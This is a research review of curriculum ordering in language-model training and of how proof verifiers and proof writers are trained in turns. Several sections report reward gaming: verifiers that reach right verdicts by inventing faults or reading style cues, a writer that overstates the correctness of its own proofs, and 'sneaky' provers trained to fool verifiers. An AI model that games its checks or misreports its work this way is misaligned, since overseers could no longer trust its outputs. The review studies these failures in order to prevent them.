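Mordig and colleagues compared easy-to-hard and random order on three kinds of computer-generated problem. The first was a chain of steps like the rope problem, and its level was the number of steps. In the second, the model had to find the total of several people's belongings, and the level was the number of amounts to add. In the third, a logic puzzle, the model had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The level was the number of characters.

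The team trained six models, with between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, on lower levels and tested them on higher ones. For example, the training chains had one to five steps and the test chains had up to 18. The team used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and compared random order with four other schedules. Two went through the levels one at a time, upwards or downwards. The other two started at one end and widened the range until it covered every level. All five schedules had the same number of training steps.

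No schedule consistently beat random order with either training method. The table gives results on the hardest test problems after reinforcement learning, for the schedule that moved up one level at a time.

| Test problems | Model | Untrained | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
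| | Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Totals of 16–19 amounts | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

The smallest Llama model reached 94% in both orders, although it should have gained the most from starting with easy problems. Before training, it found only 4% of totals with ten amounts, the highest level it practised on. The random mix included problems with six or fewer amounts, 59% of which the model could already solve, so it had successes to learn from in every round. Peano's prover also improved on a random mix.

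The schedules changed both the order of practice and the amount at each level. With chains, the one-level-at-a-time schedule ended with extra training on the hardest level, so a third of its examples had five steps, compared with a fifth in random order. The schedule that widened upwards gave about 41% of its practice to one-step problems and 7% to five-step ones. An effect of order could have cancelled out an effect of amount, but this is unlikely across so many models and schedules.

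The experiment measured accuracy at the end of training, so an easy-to-hard order might still have helped the models learn faster. The schedules were also fixed in advance, and Mordig and colleagues say their results don't rule out benefits from schedules that respond to a model's progress, or benefits for much larger models.

### What counts as difficult?

Outside artificial problems, researchers have to choose how to judge which examples are easy. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten measures of difficulty on ordinary mathematics problems. They fine-tuned three models, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 20,000 problems. For each measure, they trained one copy of each model on the problems in ascending order of that measure and another in descending order. They tested each copy on five tests of 512 problems, which gives 15 comparisons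 of the two orders for each measure.

| Measure | How it works | Direction that won more often | Wins out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | A larger model counts the steps in a solution | Most steps first | 9 |
| Symbols | A larger model rates the notation from 1 to 5 | Simplest first | 11 |
| Comprehension | A larger model rates how hard the question is to understand | Hardest first | 12 |
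| Perplexity | How improbable the model finds its own answers | Least improbable first | 11 |
| Confidence margin | Average gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest next tokens | Most confident first | 10 |
| Variability | p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed | Most variable first | 12 |

The better direction differs between measures, partly because they describe different things. Variability is highest, at 0.25, for problems that the model solves half the time, and falls to 0.09 for problems that it solves in either 10% or 90% of attempts. Ordering problems by variability therefore separates those with uncertain outcomes from those with consistent ones, rather than easy problems from hard ones.

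Jia and colleagues conclude that order matters and that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the measure. But much of the apparent benefit over random order could be noise. On ASDiv, a test of simple word problems, 52 of the 60 ordered runs beat the shuffled run for the same model. Since an order and its reverse usually both beat it, the shuffled runs may have scored low by chance. On MATH, a harder test, 18 of the 20 ordered runs with Llama beat the shuffled run, but none did with Mistral.

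Each model had only one shuffled run. With 512 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Jia and colleagues also kept the version of each model that did best on a validation set during training. That version could come at a different point under each order, so the amount of training may differ too.

The study also repeated the comparisons with a coarser order, sorting the problems into three tiers and shuffling within each. Some of the earlier results disappeared. Starting with the questions that were hardest to understand had given better results in 12 of 15 comparisons, but did so in only seven with tiers. The results for reasoning steps were more consistent. Across both versions, Gemma did better with the fewest steps first in nine of ten comparisons, while Mistral and Llama did better with the most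 steps first, the opposite of the usual advice, in 18 of 20. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama scored 70.9% with the most steps first, 60.4% with the fewest first and 62.5% in random order. These comparisons aren't independent, because each model took all five tests, but they are the study's best evidence that the direction can matter.

### A small effect in pretraining

Order could matter more in pretraining, where a model usually sees each piece of text only once. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They compared random order with three orders that each sorted the same text by one measure, which was the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. The verb score is the number of different verbs divided by the square root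 of the total number of verbs, so a passage with nine verbs, six of them different, scores 6/3 = 2.

To measure how steady training was, they calculated the gradient noise scale

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

Here G is the average gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient from batch to batch. A high B means that different batches would change the model in very different ways. Models with 14 million to 70 million parameters had noisier gradients in random order than in the sorted orders. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the layer that predicts the next token also deteriorated late in training in random order, but not in the sorted orders. The differences were small at 410 million parameters, and a comparison at one billion fitted the same trend.

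Sorting made training steadier, but it raised some test scores and lowered others. On a grammar test about questions such as "what did she buy?", sorting by verb variety raised the 31-million-parameter model's score from 55.5% to 74.2%. At 410 million parameters, the model trained in sorted order scored slightly below the one trained in random order. Sorting by word frequency lowered the 70-million-parameter model's score on phrases such as "at most" from 75.5% to 43.8%.

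Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb order for the 31-million-parameter model. With the reversed order, the model's average accuracy on eight tests was lower for most of training, and it lost the advantage over random order that the ascending order had shown late in training. So the gain didn't come from sorting alone. However, they ran this control for only one measure and one small model, and even the reversed order avoided most of the late deterioration.

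The sorted orders also changed the subject matter over time. Low-scoring text included a lot of code and tables, so sorting by word frequency put much of the code near the beginning. This order went from rare words to common ones, and the text with rare words was easier for the models to predict on average, although rare words might suggest harder text. Elgaar and Amiri point out that their results can't separate the effects of difficulty and subject. Sorting the text within each source would help separate them.

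### Choosing problems instead of reordering them

A learner can also choose what to study next. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that this can greatly reduce the resources needed for training. In their first setting, a learner has a large pool of problems, a teacher who can write a perfect worked solution to any problem, and a program that checks final answers. Writing a solution takes far more work than checking an answer, so the learner tries the problems, uses the checker to find its mistakes, and asks for solutions mainly where it needs them.

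The method trains a series of models and takes their most common answer. Each new model has to be right only three quarters of the time on its own practice problems. The method chooses those problems by weighting each one according to how much the next model's vote could improve the chance that a majority will be right.

With three models, the second model trains with three times as much weight on each problem the first got wrong as on each one it got right. The third model then practises only on problems that exactly one of the first two solved, because if both were right or both were wrong, its vote can't change the majority result. The real method uses many more models, but it also shifts practice towards problems where the majority result is still undecided. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the common filter for problems with mixed results as a rough version of the same idea.

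Their main theorem compares this method with asking for a solution to every problem. Let ε be the error rate the learner is aiming for, and let d measure how complex its possible models are. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of worked solutions falls from

d/ε to d

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% makes d/ε a hundred times larger. The number of solutions the adaptive method needs grows only with powers of log(1/ε). The logarithm triples, so even its cube would grow only 27-fold. The learner still needs about d/ε problems to try and check, so the method reduces only the number of solutions.

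A second theorem covers reinforcement learning, where the learner has no teacher and must find correct solutions by repeated attempts. If the starting model produces the right reasoning for each problem with probability at least 1/C, the number of attempts falls from about dC/ε to dC + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, it drops from 100,000d to 1,100d, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner has to search for rare successes, which takes many attempts, on only a small set of problems instead of the whole pool.

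The proofs make the strong assumptions that some model available to the learner can answer every problem correctly and that the checker is never wrong. The two results above also assume that each problem has one right answer and that a model always gives the same response to the same problem. Another theorem allows random responses, as real language models give, but guarantees only that the final system answers most problems correctly at least 60% of the time. None of the theorems requires the learner to know which problems are hard.

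The second theorem doesn't cover problems that the starting model can never solve. The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), deals with long problems by letting the learner split them into shorter ones, train on those and combine the results. This goes further than choosing from a fixed pool, because the learner creates new problems to train on.

### Do the results conflict?

Rajaraman and colleagues' theorems are consistent with the negative results of Mordig and colleagues. Mordig and colleagues gave every schedule the same number of training steps and compared the resulting models. The theorems concern how many solutions or attempts a learner needs to reach a target accuracy. They compare training on chosen problems with training on all of them, so they don't cover the effect of shuffling the chosen problems afterwards.

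This suggests that reordering a fixed set of examples does little, while choosing problems according to a model's current ability can help. Jia and colleagues found some support for selection when they trained Llama on one third of the data at a time. For four of the five measures they tried this way, most of the improvement over a random third came from the middle tier. But they chose the tiers before training, so the result shows a benefit from selecting problems but doesn't test adapting the selection as the model learns.

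The clearest evidence against the first half of this reading comes from calculus. In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to differentiate expressions, and used the rules of calculus to break hard problems into easier ones. For example, the derivative of sin(x²) is cos(x²) × 2x, and the factor 2x is the derivative of x², so differentiating x² becomes an easier practice problem. Fifty hard problems yielded a set of 847 problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the set in three orders.

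| Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 79.6% |
| Random | 70.2% |
| Hard to easy | 64.8% |
| No training | 57.0% |

These differences are much larger than any in Mordig and colleagues' table. This may be because each easier problem supplies part of the harder one's answer, although the chains in Mordig and colleagues' test also build directly on shorter chains, and order made no difference there. The hardest calculus problems were also not out of reach at the start, since the untrained model already solved 32% of them. With four attempts per problem, about 78% of groups would contain both successes and failures, enough for the model to learn from.

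With only 100 test problems, the standard error of the difference between easy-to-hard and random order is about six points if the two scores are independent, so the 9.4-point gap could be due to chance. The gap between the two sorted orders is less likely to be due to chance. The easy-to-hard run also concentrated on the two lowest levels for its first two passes, so the amount of practice at each level may have differed between runs. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more problems and several runs per order.

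Elgaar and Amiri's results are also a partial exception, since reordering the same text clearly affected very small models. Bergsma and colleagues' experiments on where to place code-heavy text are another, but the best position depended on the learning-rate schedule, so they don't support a general rule of putting easy material first.

Adapting training to a model's current state isn't enough by itself to make training better. Jia and colleagues kept the problems in random order but weighted each token according to how confident the model currently was about it. They tested six weighting schemes on two models and three sets of problems, and all 36 scores were lower than those of the ordinary shuffled runs in their main experiments. The weighted runs had no unweighted control of their own, so other differences in the set-up could be responsible. Adaptive training has to direct effort to examples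 that can teach the model something, and Rajaraman and colleagues' proofs rely on a perfect checker to find those examples.

Overall, the evidence favours random order as the default for fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. The case for choosing problems by the model's current ability is strongest when solutions or attempts take a lot of resources to produce, because the theorems show where the saving comes from, though not how large it would be for a real language model.

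### What carries over to verifiers

None of these experiments trained a verifier. The main argument for easy-first practice in reinforcement learning is that a model needs some early successes, but a verifier that judges each proof either correct or incorrect can get those by guessing. Random order was good enough for a Llama model that initially solved 4% of its hardest practice problems, so a shortage of rewards is a poor reason to start a verifier on easy proofs.

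There may be a better reason, which is that lucky guesses reward bad reasoning. Suppose a verifier finds the fault in a faulty proof with probability q and otherwise guesses. Its verdict is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2, and the share of right verdicts that come from finding the fault is

2q / (1 + q)

Only 18% of rewarded responses contain a real discovery on hard proofs with q = 0.1, compared with 75% on easier proofs with q = 0.6. Early practice on easier proofs would therefore reinforce more sound reasoning and less guesswork. These studies didn't test this prediction, which comes from the arithmetic.

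Guessing also makes variability a less reliable measure of difficulty, because an order that puts the most variable examples first would start with many proofs on which the verifier is only guessing. The knights-and-knaves puzzles are the closest comparison to step-by-step checking, because the model had to choose between two roles for each character and got the full reward only if every choice was right. A random guess succeeds one time in eight with three characters and one time in 64 with six. Order made no consistent difference on these puzzles either, which is weak evidence that it would matter little for a verifier that has to label every step of a proof.

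Rajaraman and colleagues' method suggests a way to save expert time. A developer could collect proofs with simple labels, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and ask experts to explain the faults only in proofs that the verifier misjudges. But a verifier that rejects a faulty proof for the wrong reason would get no explanation, although it needs one. The theorem has the same limit, since it reduces the number of worked solutions needed only when the learner just has to get the final answer right. If the learner must also reproduce the teacher's reasoning, it again needs about d/ε worked solutions.

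Choosing examples by the verifier's mistakes also picks out wrongly labelled proofs, because a correct verdict counts as a mistake when the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the verifier judges 90% of proofs correctly, with its errors unrelated to the labeller's. It will disagree with the label on 14% of proofs, and the label will be wrong in about a third of those cases. Once the verifier is right 99% of the time, the label will be wrong in 84% of the disagreements, so training on them would mostly teach the verifier to repeat the labeller's errors. Random order doesn't concentrate bad labels, so a developer who chooses examples by the verifier's mistakes needs to check the labels first.

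## Training a proof verifier and a proof writer in turns

A verifier can reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason and still give the right verdict, so a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't reveal the mistake. Shao and colleagues ran into this problem with DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model released in November 2025 that both judges and writes prose proofs. They trained it in rounds, first as a verifier and then as a proof writer.

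### Rewarding the right score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, favouring olympiad problems and others that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematicians scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scored 0.

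The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives its own score. At first its reward was

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scored a proof 0, a verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, one that gives 0.5 earns half, and one that gives 1 earns nothing.

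This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on the faults it reports. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier that misses this error but also gives 0, because it invents an error in a correct line, gets the same reward as one that finds the real error.

A verifier can often reach the right verdict without checking any mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule on human-graded proofs. It rejected every proof about triangles and accepted other proofs only if they contained a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and because the models that wrote the most correct proofs also tended to separate sections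 with dashes.

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the right verdict. On a harder set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with final answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which was within the noise. They suspect that the verifier had mainly learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications, and had not become much better at judging the mathematics.

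### Checking the reported faults

Shao and colleagues' solution was meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the first verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then trained the verifier further with the reward

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

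where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a correct score backed by an invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices. The verifier also practised grading analyses, so the final model could do both jobs.

On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and graded the analyses, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to accept, rather than learning to give better reasons. Having experts grade the old and new analyses would be a more independent test.

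Other verifiers also give right verdicts for wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems, which experts had annotated in full. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when it also had to give sound reasons. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

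### A writer that starts as a verifier

Once the verifier was ready, Shao and colleagues copied its parameters and trained the copy to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. They noticed that when the writer had to produce a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore rewarded the writer's self-assessment as well:

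R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), with R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. In R_Z, R_score compares the score the writer gives its own proof with the verifier's, and R_meta is the grade for the writer's analysis of that proof. The table shows the writer's maximum reward in five cases, assuming full marks for the analysis.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Highest reward |
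|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The writer earns a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and nothing for falsely claiming success. It therefore earns the most by finding and fixing faults before it finishes. But every term in the reward depends on the verifier's judgement, so a faulty proof can still earn the full reward if the verifier passes it.

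### Labels without experts

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several AI-written analyses of each proof as a guide. They then found that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, for models as well as people, and automated the labelling with this rule:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
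2. For each analysis that scores the proof 0 or 0.5, the model makes m meta-verification assessments. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

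For example, with n = 8 and k = 2, two analyses might score a proof 0, one might score it 0.5 and five might score it 1. If both analyses giving 0 are valid, the label is 0. If only one of them is valid, the proof gets no automatic label. It also gets none if both are invalid but the one giving 0.5 is valid, because only valid analyses giving the lowest score, here 0, count toward k. If all three are invalid, the label is 1.

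Repeated analyses help because a verifier that usually misses a fault may occasionally find it. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the fault, the chance that at least one of 32 finds it is about 97%, and the chance that at least two do is about 84%. These figures assume that the analyses succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic when they all come from one model. Extra analyses don't help with a fault the model never detects, so self-labelling can still pass that error on.

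In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced expert labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but don't give a rate of agreement.

### Which steps had to come first?

Some of this order was unavoidable. Experts had to score some proofs before the verifier could learn from their scores, and training the writer required something to score its proofs. The writer also had to make its subtler errors before the verifier could train on them.

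Shao and colleagues needed analyses of proofs to train their meta-verifier, so they first had to train a verifier or find another source of analyses. Kong and colleagues instead used an existing model, gpt-oss-120b, as their meta-verifier, so they could reward their verifier for its reasons as soon as its reinforcement learning began. They gave the meta-verifier an expert's annotation of each proof. Matching an analysis to the annotation is fairly easy, and the model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. However, this method requires an expert annotation for every training proof, whereas Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier can work without one.

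Other parts of the order were choices. Shao and colleagues trained the verifier before the writer in every round and started the writer from the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, they started the verifier from a model that could both verify and write proofs, which they made by fine-tuning on selected outputs from the previous round. They could instead have trained the first writer against an existing model's scores, so that the verifier trained on better proofs from the start. But if that model judged proofs poorly, the writer might have learned to exploit its errors.

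When training alternates between a verifier and a writer, training the verifier first instead of the writer changes the sequence only at the beginning and the end. The more important choices are what each model starts from, how long each stage lasts and who labels the new proofs.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These results used a heavy search that started with 64 proofs per problem and refined them up to 16 times. They show that the whole procedure can work, but not that the training order caused the success, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with another order. A fair test would train verifiers in each order with the same expert labels and compute, then have experts check which errors each verifier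 catches.

### Why committing to the verifier first can help

Game theory offers a reason to put the verifier first, in the sense that it commits to a strategy before the prover does, not that it trains earlier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a game in which the verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whether or not that is the right answer. A good outcome is complete, meaning the prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning no prover can get a "yes" when the answer is no.

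In a small example from their proofs, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" if it is 1. The verifier sees only a message from the prover, which can either send the input itself or always send 2, which reveals nothing about the input. The prover's loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes", so the loss falls as p rises. To keep the losses finite, suppose that p stays between 1% and 99%.

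| Prover's strategy | Loss if the verifier has committed to "yes" only for message 1 | Loss if the verifier adapts to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Send the input | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always send 2 | 6.64 | 1.00 |

If the verifier has already committed, the prover does better by sending the input, because that is the only way to get a "yes" when the input is 1. The verifier then answers correctly every time. If the prover commits first, it does better by always sending 2, because any useful message would also help the verifier answer "no". The verifier can then only guess.

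Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which differ in when each player commits to a strategy and when the problem appears. Only two guarantee a complete and sound outcome at every equilibrium, a point where neither player can gain by changing strategy. In both, the verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem. If the verifier sees the problem before committing, it can fix its answer in advance and never learn to check a proof. If both players commit at the same time, before the problem appears, they can reach a sound outcome, but they can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover.

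The theorem doesn't imply that training a verifier first will make it sound. It assumes that the verifier's strategy is chosen to account for how the best prover would respond, whereas Shao and colleagues trained their verifier on existing proofs. The theorem also assumes that a perfect strategy is available to the verifier, and a neural network may not be able to learn one.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues alternated small updates to the prover and the verifier, so neither had a lasting first move. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. Every "yes" the verifier output was still correct. A second verifier, trained with a fully cooperative prover, was wrong every time it output "yes".

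They also found that training order had a small effect in a task that involved finding a coloured plus sign in an image. Teaching the prover to solve the task before the game started made training faster, but continuing that early training until the prover stopped improving made the results worse.

### Alternating rounds with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In each round, they first trained the verifier on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a prover to play two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in the "sneaky" role.

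Each round began with both models reset to their starting parameters. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, not the amount of training, so neither longer training nor forgetting can explain differences between earlier and later verifiers. This makes the results unusually clear evidence of how the rounds affect a verifier.

Later verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had used about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a verifier ten times smaller, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

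The rounds were necessary to produce the harder examples, because each round's prover had to be trained before it could write solutions. But each new verifier learned from old and new solutions mixed together. The improvement therefore came from which examples were available, and it doesn't show that a verifier should be trained on them in the order they were produced.

The helpful prover wrote solutions that stayed easy for people to check, but it was less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by splitting the prover's work between two models. They first trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check.

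The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in the original way. Kim and Lee changed the number of models as well as the order, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the solver first. They suggest that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

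Kirchner and colleagues train a verifier, then a prover, then a new verifier, and so on. Kim and Lee follow the same order, with a translator in place of the prover. They describe each round as translator first, then verifier, but they start by training a verifier on the output of the untrained translator.

### Training in turns or together

A turn can last for a whole stage of training, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, or for as little as a single step. *RL Tango* (2025) describes two separate models trained in short turns. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps. After that, the generator, which solves mathematics problems, takes three training steps for each step of the verifier.

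Early in this schedule, the generator was still weak and most of its solutions were wrong, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything. The developers fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer. A verifier trained alongside a weak generator needs a correction like this or a separate supply of good solutions.

The developers also tried freezing one model at a time on a simple task of joining the last letters of several words. The verifier soon stopped improving when they froze the generator. When they froze the verifier instead, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and ended up worse than one trained without a verifier. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate, so this second result is evidence against relying on a poor verifier, not against training a good one first.

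*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) tests the second case by training a verifier, freezing it, and then training a generator to revise its answers using the verifier's comments. The generator's first-attempt accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms, although ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. The reward was based on whether the final answer was correct, so fooling the frozen verifier would not have increased it. The proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2 can earn reward by fooling its verifier, which is a reason to keep updating that verifier.

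A verifier can also improve too quickly. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to tell reference answers from generated ones, and its verdict is the generator's only reward. If the judge confidently rejected every attempt, the generator would have little to learn from. The developers therefore skip some of the judge's updates, but limit how many they skip in a row so that the judge keeps up with the generator.

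*RAD-2* (2026) directly compares training schedules, though not for proofs. Training a generator and a discriminator (a model that scores the generator's outputs) together gave faster progress and a better final result than training the generator first and the discriminator second. That two-stage order is the reverse of Shao and colleagues', and it kept the generator from benefiting from the trained discriminator's feedback.

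*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison in mathematics. It trained a single model both to solve problems with final answers and to judge its own solutions. The table shows the average share of problems solved across six tests, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
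|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verifying only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of verifying, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the two tasks beat training on both in every step at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. But the 3.1-point gap, for the largest model, comes mostly from three short competition tests, and on the two largest tests, training on both in every step was slightly better. With the 3-billion-parameter model, training on verification alone did as well as any combination, so the schedule may matter less than whether the model practises verification at all. No run tested the most obvious reversal, solving first and verifying second.

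These scores measure problem-solving. To test verification, Chen and colleagues compared the models trained on only one task by having them judge another model's solutions.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Solving only | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Verifying only | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Learning to verify improved verification accuracy at all three model sizes, while learning to solve problems raised it for one model, lowered it for another and barely changed it for the third. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had also found that learning to solve problems did not improve a model's ability to check proofs. Verification practice made the three models about as good at solving problems as direct practice did, so starting a proof writer from a trained verifier, as Shao and colleagues did, looks more promising than the reverse. But Chen and colleagues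 judged solutions only by their final answers, and a model that learns to recognise wrong answers may not learn to find the faulty step in a proof.

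## Choosing which errors a verifier learns to find first

To order a verifier's training examples from easy to hard, a developer needs a measure of how hard each proof is to check. Most measures used for provers describe how hard a problem is to solve, which can be very different.

### Hard to solve or hard to check

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Checking a proof can also be harder than writing one. It is easy to prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x. Since (x − 1)² is never negative, x² + 1 ≥ 2x, and dividing by x gives the result. Suppose a student instead starts from x + 1/x ≥ 2, multiplies by x, rearranges to get (x − 1)² ≥ 0, and concludes that the claim holds because this last line is true. Every line is true, but the argument starts from the claim it is supposed to prove. The same method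 would "prove" that 1 = −1, because squaring both sides gives 1 = 1. To judge the student's proof, a verifier has to check the direction of the argument and whether each step is reversible.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how the two kinds of difficulty are related. In the study, 15 language models judged one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, as well as questions on general knowledge and reasoning. A problem counted as hard if few of the models' attempts at it succeeded. The models recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, but their success at catching wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. It depended more on which model had made the error, with stronger models' errors being harder to detect.

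The models in this study had no special training as verifiers, and the study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Even so, the results suggest that sorting proofs by how hard the problem is to solve would mostly sort them by the risk of a false alarm, rather than by how hard their errors are to find. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models that learn from pairs of responses. It scores prompt complexity separately from how hard the two responses are to tell apart, and builds different training orders from the two scores.

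### Four possible orders

One option is to order proofs by the type of error they contain. Take the theorem that |x + 1/x| ≥ 2 for every nonzero real number x. A correct proof uses the argument above for positive x, then applies the result to −x when x is negative. The table shows four ways to get the proof wrong.

| Error | Faulty version | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | Expands (x − 1)² as x² − x + 1 | Redo the algebra |
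| Missing case | Proves the claim for positive x and stops | Compare the cases covered with the theorem |
| Misused theorem | Applies a rule about averages of positive numbers to x and 1/x | Check the rule's conditions, since x may be negative |
| False lemma | Claims that x + 1/x always increases with x when x is positive | Try x = ½ and x = 1, which give 2.5 and 2 |

These errors call for different checks, so an order based on error type could teach one check at a time. But it's hard to say in advance which type is easiest. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 97 faulty proofs into three groups. Before training, their smallest verifier caught 53% of the proofs that made unjustified assumptions, 43% of those with gaps in the logic and 41% of those that relied on invented results. After training, it caught 62%, 57% and 56%. The first group has only 15 proofs, so its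 higher rates could be due to chance.

Length is easier to measure. A verifier that labels each step correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, labels every step correctly in 90% of five-step proofs, 75% of 14-step proofs and 45% of 40-step proofs. But a long proof may be routine algebra, and a short one may skip the step that matters.

Developers could also start with proofs by weak models and move on to proofs by stronger ones. Zhou and colleagues' results support using the model's strength as a measure of difficulty, though they didn't test it as a training order. Stronger models make fewer errors, so the later stages would contain too few faulty proofs unless developers collected extra ones.

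Finally, a curriculum could begin with the most reliable labels. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that easy-first training can help when labels are noisy or training time is short, although its experiments did not involve verifiers. Easy examples often have more reliable labels, so sorting by reliability may also sort by difficulty. The least reliable labels would come last, when they might have a stronger effect on the final model.

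### Step labels from Lean

Ordering by error type requires data that records where each proof goes wrong and how. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got much of this information from Lean. They started with about 17,800 formal statements and had a Claude model attempt each one in numbered steps. Each step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean command that carries it out. The model couldn't see Lean's response, so its mistakes stayed in the proof.

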